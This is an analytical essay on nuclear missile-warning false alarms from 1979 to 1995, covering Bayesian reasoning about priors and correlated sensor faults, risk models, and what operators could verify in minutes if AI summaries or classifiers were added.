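If redundant sensors share one in 100 of their false alarms, the chance that an alarm from all of them is real falls from near-certainty to about 50%. Ashton Carter, later a US defence secretary, recognised this danger in 1987. According to the summary of his work in *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), he thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they had a common failure mode.

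A fused score can hide this problem, because software that treats the sensors as independent would display 99% in every row of the table. Engineers would also find it very hard to establish from experience that shared false alarms were rare enough. To be 95% confident that the sensors shared fewer than one false alarm in 100, they would need to see about 300 false alarms without a shared one, which would take three centuries at one serious false alarm a year. They have to look instead for software, power supplies and communication links that the sensors have in common.

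The second sensor can also provide evidence by detecting nothing. If radar would detect 99% of missiles on a given path by a certain time, an empty screen has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.01. In the crisis example, that would reduce the odds of an attack from 9.91 to about 0.099, and the probability from 91% to 9%. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applied similar reasoning to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which people misinterpreted at the time.

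### What a confidence score assumes

Any percentage given for the chance of an attack depends on a prior, whether or not the display shows it. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and its score of 99% is accurate for that mixture. In service, the mixture might be closer to the one Sodders reported, with 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The odds that the track was real would then be 99 ÷ 1,200 = 0.083, a probability of about 8%. An officer reading "99%" could not know this unless the display also gave the prior.

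Counting a crisis twice can also distort the estimate. If the software's 91% estimate already accounted for the crisis, a commander who raised the odds another thousandfold because of it would get 99.99%.

Warning staff have had a similar problem without any AI. The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair as writing that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so intelligence pointing to an attack and a false alarm from one sensor could have produced "high confidence". NORAD also worried about sabotage, and in a crisis it would have counted an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. Blair was describing Cold War practice, and it is unclear how much of it survives.

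Intelligence should affect the assessment, since an alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis. But the prior probability of an attack is mainly a political judgement about what an adversary wants and fears. People can supply context missing from the sensor data, such as progress in private talks or an announced exercise. They can also badly misjudge the prior, especially if their own side's preparations have alarmed the adversary and they mistake its reaction for preparation to attack. For a rare event, overestimating the prior a hundredfold distorts the odds as much as underestimating the sensor's false-alarm rate a hundredfold.

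### The American conference counts

The most detailed public record of American alarms is NORAD's count of the meetings that staff held to discuss them. Marsh (1985) published the figures in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Staff called a missile display conference to evaluate a detection. If they thought there might be a threat, they called a threat assessment conference, which included more senior officers. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

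| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Staff evaluated 999 possible threats in seven years, and only six led to threat assessment conferences. There is no public record of the United States ever holding a missile attack conference.

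Marsh attributes the rising numbers to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so they do not necessarily mean that the system was becoming less reliable. Conferences were also not always caused by sensor errors. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, gives the reasons for the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980. One followed a real Soviet training launch and another a radar detection of a falling rocket body. The other two came from faults inside the warning system, and the duty officer called one of those partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack.

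### From false alarms to the risk of war

Marsh treated the six threat assessment conferences as single-sensor false alarms, occurring about once a year. She warned that a president willing to launch on one sensor's evidence could therefore face a false alarm nearly every year. She also calculated the risk if a launch required evidence from both kinds of sensor. For a false attack by intercontinental missiles, she assumed that two false alarms would have to occur within 27 minutes of each other to leave enough time for a launch. The chance was 27 minutes out of the 525,600 in a year, or about 0.000051, which implied an average wait of at least 19,467 years.

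This estimate depends almost entirely on the two kinds of sensor producing false alarms independently. If one in ten of those yearly false alarms affected both kinds, a false alarm on both would occur about once every ten years.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data to make a much more alarming estimate. If both superpowers adopted a policy of launching on warning, they estimated, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They thought both sides would feel forced into that policy in a serious crisis because there would be almost no time to decide otherwise.

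Marsh had already objected to an earlier paper by Crissey and Sennott, which counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. Her objection was reasonable, because crews quickly dismissed most of these events. But in a crisis the danger comes from the few events that staff cannot resolve in time, so the result depends heavily on how much time they have.

Barrett and colleagues assume that the time staff need to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with an average of about 3.5 minutes. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is then e^(−w/3.5). At the 1983 rate, staff would evaluate about 21 possible threats in a 30-day crisis. The chance that at least one remained unresolved would be about 7% if they had 20 minutes for each, and about 70% if they had 10. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the exact shape of the distribution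 is a guess, but software that helped staff check alarms faster could considerably reduce the risk of an unresolved alarm.

The full model covers false alarms in both the United States and Russia. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to cause a disaster. In the main sequence, a false alarm reaches the level of a missile attack conference, and a leader orders a launch in response. The model estimates how often each step occurs and combines the results, with separate calculations for calm periods and crises.

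The average estimate was a 2% chance of inadvertent nuclear war each year. The median was 0.9%, and the 90% range ran from 0.02% to 7%. About half the average risk came from crises, even though crises were rare in the model. Under the assumption that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm periods, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how leaders would react. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues had one relevant case, in which Russian leaders considered a response to a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 and did not launch. From this case, their statistical method produced an average launch probability of one in three. For crises they had no cases, and the average was one in two. Both averages reflect a lack of data more than evidence about leaders. The data on false alarms are also old, because NORAD stopped publishing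 them in the mid-1980s.

Martin Hellman had earlier estimated the risk of deterrence failing between the United States and Russia, from all causes, at around 1% a year. The model's result is similar, but this supports the model only modestly. Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman, so the two results are not fully independent.

### Can anyone estimate the prior?

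Critics can reasonably object that the prior is unknowable. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that Congress requested, found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. Human intentions and perceptions add uncertainty. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, favours using methods from nuclear power and spaceflight but accepts that they are difficult to apply to deterrence. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, whereas deterrence provides few failures to count and involves adversaries who may try to deceive each other.

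The absence of a nuclear war so far does not show that the risk of one is low. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual risk as high as 8%. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly argues that the Cold War's base rate of zero does not reflect low risk.

The decision still depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, even if no one will estimate that prior. A president who launches after one alarm is acting as if an attack was already fairly likely, while one who waits may be assuming it was unlikely. *What Are the Odds* (2013) argues that the scarcity of data is a reason to use Bayesian methods, since classical statistics needs many more cases. Bayesian methods can start from a degree of belief, which people can state and challenge.

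A rough estimate of the prior may also be enough. With the example sensor, an alarm is more likely real than false only if the prior is above about one in 10,000. To be 99% sure from that sensor alone that an alarm is real, a commander would need a prior of about one in 100. Advisers who cannot agree on an exact figure might still agree that the chance of an attack in the past hour was well below both thresholds.

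Models can be more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the total risk, a view the National Academies share. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the median annual risk falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines farther from each other's coasts, because leaders have more time to resolve false alarms. Lowering alert levels half the time also cuts the modeled risk by about half, but this result follows almost directly from the assumption that a country on lowered alert would not launch.

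Advisers may disagree about the prior by a factor of a thousand. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* raises the question of how to handle this uncertainty. Suppose advisers think one in a million and one in a thousand are equally plausible. The probability that the alarm is real is then about 83%, not the 46% they would get by averaging the results for each prior, 1% and 91%. An alarm is roughly 11 times more likely if the higher prior is correct, so the alarm is evidence for the higher prior. An unresolved disagreement about the adversary can therefore make a false alarm look convincing, and advisers are much more likely to resolve it in the days before an alarm than in the minutes after one.

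## How people recognised false alarms in the past

Warning staff have sometimes had to judge an alarm within minutes, before they could settle their disagreements. The public record covers four false alarms in enough detail to show how they did it. The American government has released memos that officials wrote within days of the 1979 and 1980 alarms. Most of the detail about the 1983 Soviet alarm and the 1995 Russian alarm comes from people who spoke about them afterwards.

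| Alarm | What the warning showed | Cause | Main reasons for doubt | Time taken | How far the alert went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, US | About 1,400 Soviet missiles | Test data on the live system | Satellites and radars had detected nothing | 6 to 8 minutes | Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off |
| June 1980, US | Anything from 2 to 2,020 missiles | Faulty chip | No detections, and the counts made no sense | Doubts within minutes, 32 minutes to close | Bomber crews started their engines and a command aircraft took off |
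| September 1983, USSR | Five American missiles | Sunlight on high clouds | Too few missiles, and an unproven system | A few minutes to judge, over 20 to be sure | No known alert of nuclear forces |
| January 1995, Russia | One missile rising near Norway | Research rocket | Its path led away from Russia | About 8 minutes | The president said he activated his nuclear briefcase |

### Test data on the live screens

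On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack, and its computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The best account is Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, received it from his military assistant in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

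NORAD staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and they began the checks they would make for a real one. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed problems in less than a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the warning satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found no missiles, although both systems were working.

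The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, whose members judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured up to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way. The test data ran for only three of those minutes.

Hart and Goldwater explained that the satellites and newest coastal radars sent their readings directly to all four main command posts. An officer in the Pentagon could therefore compare NORAD's conclusion with detections that had never passed through NORAD's computers.

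According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the apparent attack came from software that was then testing NORAD's computers and somehow reached the live display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. According to the U.S. Space Force's *721st msg*, the test simulated a third world war on an offline backup system. Investigators spent four months trying to reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that they could not and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

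NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a test centre outside the mountain that cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

Accounts disagree about how far the alert went. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft moved and that no nuclear force went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that missile crews went to the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had a reason to reassure the president, but many officers would have known what orders were given. His account is probably closer to the truth, and later writers may have confused the bomber crews' response with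 what happened during the June 1980 alarm.

The best-known story about the November alarm may similarly combine two nights. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other systems had detected nothing. Gates linked this to the exercise data, as does the National Security Archive, but a later Archive posting gives the November count as 1,400. In June 1980, a display did show about 2,000 missiles in the small hours, and the same posting quotes Odom calling that night's conference "eerie". Brzezinski or Gates could have confused the two nights.

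### A chip that wrote twos

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the number quickly rose to 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch, but within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

The display then cleared. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, describes what followed. Six minutes after the first warning, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

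Hart and Goldwater found that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the screens in different places did not match. A White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later also emphasised the sensors that reported directly to SAC and the Pentagon.

Staff took much longer to close the alarm than to doubt it. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to settle the matter. Under standard procedure, the conference sent the Pacific Command's airborne command post towards the runway, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD officer's chronology, records that the Atlantic Command also wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles. If the sensors had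 been harder to check, this human mistake could have looked like confirmation of the alarm.

The fault was in a small computer that prepared NORAD's messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed blank. This was useful evidence that no attack was under way, but it also meant NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending to the other command posts.

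The same error had occurred for six seconds on 28 May. After the alarm of 3 June, engineers installed a software check to catch a repeat. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in its earlier configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The error recurred, but the check did not immediately recognise it, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again. SAC ended that alert after 17 minutes.

Officials then changed the procedure as well as the equipment. Budura reports that SAC would now wait to start engines until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or data arrived directly from the sensors, rather than acting on the count alone. This made a needless alert less likely but would delay the bombers in a real attack.

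### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker near Moscow reported that an American intercontinental missile was heading for the Soviet Union, and then reported four more. The reports came from Oko, the Soviet Union's new network of warning satellites. The officer on duty was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov.

The report came at a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner at the start of the month, killing all 269 people aboard. NATO was also about to station missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared these could reach them within minutes.

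Petrov judged the alarm false. His training had taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five seemed absurd. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new and had a doubtful record. The ground radars still showed nothing after several minutes.

The empty radar screens were weaker evidence than the other two reasons. The radars could not detect missiles below the horizon, and a missile from the American interior would have taken at least ten minutes to rise above it. Until then, the screens would have been empty whether or not the attack was real, so they were almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about one, in Bayes' rule).

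In 2013 Petrov told the BBC that another group of operators had registered no missiles, but that the rules required him to go by the computer. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, though other accounts of what he told his superiors differ. He was never sure he was right, and he relaxed only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed.

Investigators traced the alarm to a rare alignment of the satellites, the sun and some high clouds. Engineers later reduced the risk by checking Oko's reports against a satellite in a different orbit. Petrov's commanders praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in the duty log. He said they withheld a reward because giving him one would have meant punishing the influential people who built the system. An officer who heard how Petrov was treated might have been slower to overrule the computer in a later alarm.

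### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets Russian radar crews were used to seeing from there, and its early flight resembled that of an American missile fired from a submarine. According to *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), published by the news agency Inter Press Service, the launch looked like the start of an American attack on Russia's radars.

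Petrov's main argument would have been less reassuring here. A single missile would be a poor way to destroy an enemy's forces, but its warhead could explode high above Russia and blind the radars before a larger strike. Russian planners had considered that possibility for years.

The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. He said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal that connects the president with the military command. The radar crews kept tracking the rocket, and after about eight minutes they could tell that it was not heading for Russia. It came down in the sea near Spitsbergen.

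Russian satellites watching the American missile fields detected no launches, which could help rule out a massive attack from American silos. But they were poorly placed to detect a launch from the northern seas, so they could not confirm or contradict the radar's detection of a single object.

Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks in advance. The message reached officials in Moscow but not the radar crews, who therefore lacked the most useful piece of evidence.

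### If a summary had come first

If a language model had summarised the warning in each case, and the duty officers had read the summary instead of the displays, the outcome would have depended mainly on what data the model received.

In November 1979, the important clue was that NORAD's display showed an attack while the sensor displays were empty. A model that received only the output of NORAD's computers would not have had this clue. It would have faithfully described the large, well-organised attack shown in that output, and the officers would have had no reason to doubt the description. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* makes a similar point about the display itself.

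A trained classifier could have made the false alarm of 1979 worse. Developers would have trained it partly on simulated attacks, and the 1979 alarm came from a simulation, so the classifier might have scored it as an unusually clear example of a real attack.

A model that also received the direct sensor data could have found the mismatch within seconds. The officers found it in about a minute, so most of the time that could have been saved was in the roughly five minutes they then needed to agree. Labelling every test message would have been a simpler remedy and needed no AI, but the software would have had to keep the label when it passed the message on.

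Automation would have helped most in the false alarms of June 1980. A program that compared the command posts' displays would have found at once that SAC's showed 200 incoming missiles and NORAD's showed none. NORAD soon added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard way to detect corrupted messages. The sender runs each message through a formula and attaches the result. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means the message changed on the way. NORAD also installed a screen that showed its staff what the other command posts were receiving. GAO blamed the alarms partly on the lack of such ordinary engineering checks.

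However, the check that engineers installed after 3 June shows the danger of relying on a single automatic safeguard. They wrote it for this particular error within days of seeing it, and it still missed the next occurrence. Comparing the screens and listening to NORAD over the telephone did not require anyone to predict what form the fault would take.

In June 1980, officers knew something was wrong because the missile counts jumped from 2 to 200 to 2,020 and differed between command posts. A language model could have hidden the fault when summarising these reports. If it had combined them into "between 200 and 2,020 missiles", the contradiction would have looked like a plausible range. It might also have left out the claim that 220 missiles had already landed, which was the easiest one for an officer to disprove.

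An AI summary of the warning Petrov received would almost certainly have included the number of launches, which was his main reason for doubt. Even a summary as short as "Five launches detected, reliability high" includes it. But Petrov also distrusted the satellites from his experience of working with them, and a model could have taken their faults into account only if someone had put the maintenance history into its data. The words "reliability high" would have given him a reason to believe the warning. According to Petrov, the real computer did rate the warning's reliability at the highest level.

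Software could also have found the cause before he did. The positions of the sun and the satellites are predictable to the second, so a program could have warned that the sensor was pointed towards an area where reflections were likely. But engineers would have needed to know that sunlight on clouds could look like a launch, and the alarm happened because their system did not allow for this. A model trained on the satellite's earlier readings might have flagged an unusual one without identifying the cause, but a new satellite network has few earlier readings to train on.

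A language model could have helped most in the 1995 case, because matching an unknown rocket with a diplomatic notice is mainly a search problem, and a search can take seconds. If the notice had been in a database available to the warning centre, a model's summary might have begun, "Norway announced a research launch from this area." The radar crews could then have checked whether the rocket's path matched the announced one, and the alarm might never have reached Yeltsin.

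Getting the notice into the database would have been the hard part, because government offices had not passed it on. A checklist requiring the foreign ministry to telephone the warning centre would also have worked. A matching notice alone should not be enough to dismiss a warning, because an enemy could time an attack to coincide with an announced launch. Without the notice, a model would have had only the radar track and might have described the rocket as a probable submarine missile, as the crews did. Neither the crews nor the model could have determined the rocket's direction sooner.

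### How close these alarms came to war

Officials disagreed about the American alarms from the start. Brown wrote in November 1979 that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread, and that the people involved had shown good judgement. Seven months later he told Carter that the new false alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He called the situation "very serious", though he still trusted the human safeguards.

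Hart and Goldwater flatly rejected the idea that the alarms of June 1980 had brought nuclear war close. Starting the bombers' engines protected the aircraft from a surprise attack, and a launch would have required many more steps, all controlled by senior leaders. GAO nevertheless wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The two judgements are compatible, since GAO did not claim that the United States had nearly fired.

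The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets had reason to worry, and he criticised complacency in Washington. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start one of their own. An unnamed defence official said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

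The political scientist Scott Sagan gives a strong reason not to be reassured by the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Officers could compare the false data with sensors that showed no attack, and they did so on ordinary days. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if there had been a serious crisis, other evidence might have seemed to confirm the false data. Sagan also argues that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid asking why the system allowed such a small fault to spread so far.

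The danger posed by the 1983 alarm is harder to judge. Blair called it the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought that a report from Petrov confirming the attack could have persuaded a deeply suspicious leadership to strike first. But Petrov could not launch anything himself. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to use nuclear weapons could not have rested on a single warning system and would have required matching evidence from satellites, radars and intelligence.

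The Russian government had an obvious interest in saying so, and written rules are only a partial guide to what frightened leaders would do. Still, the popular story that one man saved the world by refusing to press a button is very probably wrong. If Petrov had confirmed the warning, his superiors would have had perhaps ten more minutes in which the radars could contradict it, and the danger was that they might not have waited.

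In 1995 the alarm reached President Yeltsin, but relations between Russia and the United States were much better by then. Sceptics suspect that Yeltsin played up his use of the nuclear briefcase to look commanding during an unpopular war in Chechnya. There is no good public evidence that he came close to ordering a launch. But his account suggests that, even in calm times, a single unexplained radar track could start the procedure for a nuclear decision.

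### What the successes can prove

Procedures greatly helped people recognise these false alarms. In 1979 and 1980, officers compared sources because they had direct lines to the sensors and were required to confer. Procedures also escalated the alerts further than anyone intended, as when a conference meant to calm people down led to the launch of a command aircraft. Individual judgement mattered most in 1983, when, in Petrov's account, he chose not to rely on the computer even though the rules favoured it.

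The four cases are a poor measure of how reliably people recognise false alarms. They are famous partly because they ended well and someone was free to talk about them. The public did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012, and other countries' records are far less open. Even if the four cases were a fair sample, four successes out of four would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence.

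A more basic problem with the record is that none of the warnings was real, so an officer who dismissed every one without looking would have been right every time. The cases show that people could find good reasons to reject false data, but not that the same people would have accepted a true warning in time. In June 1980, Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real warning.

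Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts after the staff had decided that the data were wrong and everyone was searching for the source. They asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first. An enemy who could put a few false numbers on American screens might do so to cause such confusion before an attack, and the officers would then have to recognise the real missiles while still looking for the fault.

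## What an operator can and cannot check in the time available

A warning officer who has minutes to tell real missiles from a fault can test only a few of the claims on the screen. Saltini and colleagues write that human analysts verify what the automated systems produce, but that nuclear timelines are so short that software set up in advance performs many of the tasks. The checks left to people depend on which claims they can test quickly and what they can test them against.

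### What counts as a check

Checking a claim means testing it against something that does not depend on the system that made it, in less time than it would take to redo the analysis. For example, finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer in seconds. Similarly, an officer can check whether a radar has detected a missile without reprocessing the satellite data that raised the alarm.

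A check is also useful only if its result would differ between a real attack and a false alarm. An officer learns nothing from an empty radar screen if any missiles would still be below the horizon, as they would have been when Petrov's radars showed nothing.

Neither reading a model's explanation nor approving or vetoing its assessment is a check in this sense, though both look like oversight. The same system produces the explanation and the claim, and an operator can approve or veto an assessment without testing anything.

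Requiring two actions to release a missile warning guards against a slip of the hand, but it doesn't help the operator judge whether the warning is correct. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 STRATCOM document that Hayes's institute obtained under freedom of information law. The document covers warning of attacks on North America and theatre warning, which alerts American forces abroad to shorter-range missiles. Operators of the theatre system had to take two separate actions to release a report, but they had no more evidence at the second than at the first. In a crisis, the site commander could drop the second action.

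### Checks that fit into minutes

An officer or commander could ask five useful questions. The table marks which times are assumptions.

| Question | Who can answer it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the equipment working? | Warning officer, from a status board | Seconds (assumed) |
| Does a different kind of sensor agree? | Warning officer | 3 to 7 minutes after the first assessment (Marsh) |
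| Do the people at the sensor site see it too? | Warning officer, by telephone | About a minute (assumed) |
| Where did each statement come from? | Warning officer or analyst | About 15 seconds a statement, if the software keeps a record (assumed) |
| Does the attack make political and military sense? | Intelligence staff, advisers, the leader | A minute for a first view, days for a good one (assumed) |

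To check the equipment, an officer needs an up-to-date status report and has to know what it measures. The 2011 instruction, which newer procedures may have replaced, rated each family of sensors by how much of its assigned area it could cover. Green meant at least 75% and red meant less than 25%, so sensors rated green could still have a blind spot over the stretch of ocean that mattered. The theatre rules were stricter. According to Hayes, an area counted as green only if satellites could see all of it from two angles, and operators had to report at once any outage they expected to last more than two minutes.

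A status board is good for spotting equipment that has stopped working. It would not have helped in November 1979, when the satellites and radars were working and the false attack came from test software. A classifier could also mislabel a missile unlike any in its training data while the board showed no fault.

**A second kind of sensor** provides the strongest of the five checks, but also the slowest. Marsh estimated that in the 1985 system, satellites gave a "quick look" within 30 seconds of a launch, and a report with the launch point and direction followed 90 seconds later. The computers took another 30 seconds to judge whether the launch was a threat, and radar detected the missile three to seven minutes after that. Radar detection took longer if a submarine fired its missile on an unusually low path.

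In Marsh's account, NORAD's commander reported "high confidence" once more than one family of sensors had confirmed the threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes a similar rule, under which no significant action followed until a second source had verified the satellite's detection, unless a single source provided early and substantial evidence.

A radar can also be wrong on its own. According to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile in 1979, which led to a threat assessment conference. Sensors may also agree that something is coming but disagree on how much. Marsh warned that if a satellite and a radar placed one launch in slightly different spots, the display might show two launches.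 Debris could make four or five missiles look like 30. An officer should therefore ask separately whether the sensors agree that there is an attack and whether they agree on its size.

**The sensor site.** NORAD's staff telephoned the sites to confirm what their own screens showed. Operators of the newest coastal radars also said how much they trusted each report, which helps because they know their equipment's quirks. The call is a useful check only if the voice line does not run through the system under suspicion and the person who answers can see more than the warning centre can. The second condition may become harder to meet because the new satellites will form tracks on board, so the ground crew may see the same short message as the officer who calls them.

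An operator can also mistake silence for confirmation. In the theatre procedure, the person running the voice conference polled each participant in turn, said "Nothing Heard" if nobody answered, and moved on. This is sensible when missiles are in the air, but it leaves the operator without confirmation from any site that didn't answer.

While waiting for radar, staff can look for a harmless cause. In the 1980s one group at NORAD compared each detection with more than 4,000 known objects in space, and another reported on solar activity. Both are good checks because they are quick and use data other than the warning sensors' readings of the event. They could help identify a falling rocket body or a glint of sunlight, if someone has thought to look for that cause.

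An officer who reads "five missiles" in an AI summary should be able to select the phrase and see which sensor it came from and when. Without such a record, tracing the source could take several telephone calls. Even with one, the link might lead only to another summary, or to a genuine report that does not support the claim.

Duplicate messages are another problem. The system that STRATCOM described in 2011 sent each sensor message by a fast route and a slow one, in case one failed, and software deleted the second copy. This is easy when the copies are identical but much harder once a language model has reworded them.

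Reports can also change after a model has summarised them. A theatre site that released a false report had to cancel it immediately, by data message and by voice. If it had reported one missile under two track numbers, it had to cancel one of the tracks. A summary written before the cancellation would still count two missiles. Each statement in a summary therefore needs a time as well as a source, and the display should mark any statement whose source has withdrawn its report.

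Checking whether an apparent attack makes political and military sense requires people who know the adversary, recent events and what an attack of that size could achieve. This check does not depend on the sensors, so it still works when they share a fault. Marsh thought a massive launch was fairly easy to judge, because it strongly indicated a real attack, and that a single missile was the hardest case, especially one from the ocean, which also left less time. The check fails if the adversary reasons differently from how the advisers expect. For example, an enemy who knew that American officers would dismiss a five-missile attack as absurd might start with an attack of that size.

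### What a few minutes cannot settle

An officer cannot find out what a model left out of its summary without going back to the reports. Reading 40 reports at 15 seconds each would take ten minutes and would mean redoing the model's work. A fixed form with a box for every sensor, whether or not it had detected anything, would help because people notice an empty box more easily than a missing sentence.

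Operators also don't have time to establish why a classifier gave a particular label to an unfamiliar signal. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) describe three obstacles. Tests show how often a system is right overall, but not whether it is right in a particular case. AI systems also make some mistakes that people would easily avoid, so an operator cannot assume that the software is right about a case that looks easy. Finally, the reasons for an output often lie in calculations that nobody can readily interpret.

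Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, also thinks this opacity is a particular problem under the time pressure of a nuclear decision. Researchers can make some models easier to interpret, but she reports that this reduces their performance. A more practical option is to keep the original infrared images on the display, so that an experienced operator can look at the heat source and form an opinion separate from the classifier's.

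An officer cannot check in the time available whether two sources share a fault, because that takes engineers weeks. At best, engineers could give the officer a list of shared parts in advance, which would be a reason to treat agreement between some sources with caution.

An operator also cannot tell from one alarm whether a confidence score is well calibrated. A score of 90% is well calibrated if about 90% of the cases that receive it turn out to be real. Telling a true rate of 90% from one of 80% takes roughly 80 comparable cases with known outcomes.

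Sensors cannot measure what the adversary intends. Even if every satellite and radar tracked the same five missiles, they could be a test that went off course or a launch by a crew without orders. Intelligence may make one explanation more likely, but a few more minutes of sensor data will rarely show which is correct.

In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a workshop with 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that presenters were more concerned when AI outputs are meant to support a rapid decision and people cannot validate them than when people can validate them and are not under time pressure.

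This combines two separate questions, how much time there is and whether any independent test exists. Some outputs fall in between:

| | An independent test exists | No independent test exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Days or weeks** | Prediction that a part will fail: engineers can remove and inspect it | Forecast of how a rival would react to an attack |
| **Minutes** | Launch report that radar can confirm | Judgement of why the missiles were launched |

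Extra time does little to help an operator check the forecast, because there is nothing to compare it with except other opinions. The launch report is urgent but quite testable. This may be why participants could place early warning among the lower-risk uses when it runs on conventional rule-based software. They became more worried when the discussion turned to generative AI. Saltini reasons differently but reaches a similar view. She thinks AI is most useful in narrow functions with built-in backup systems and human oversight.

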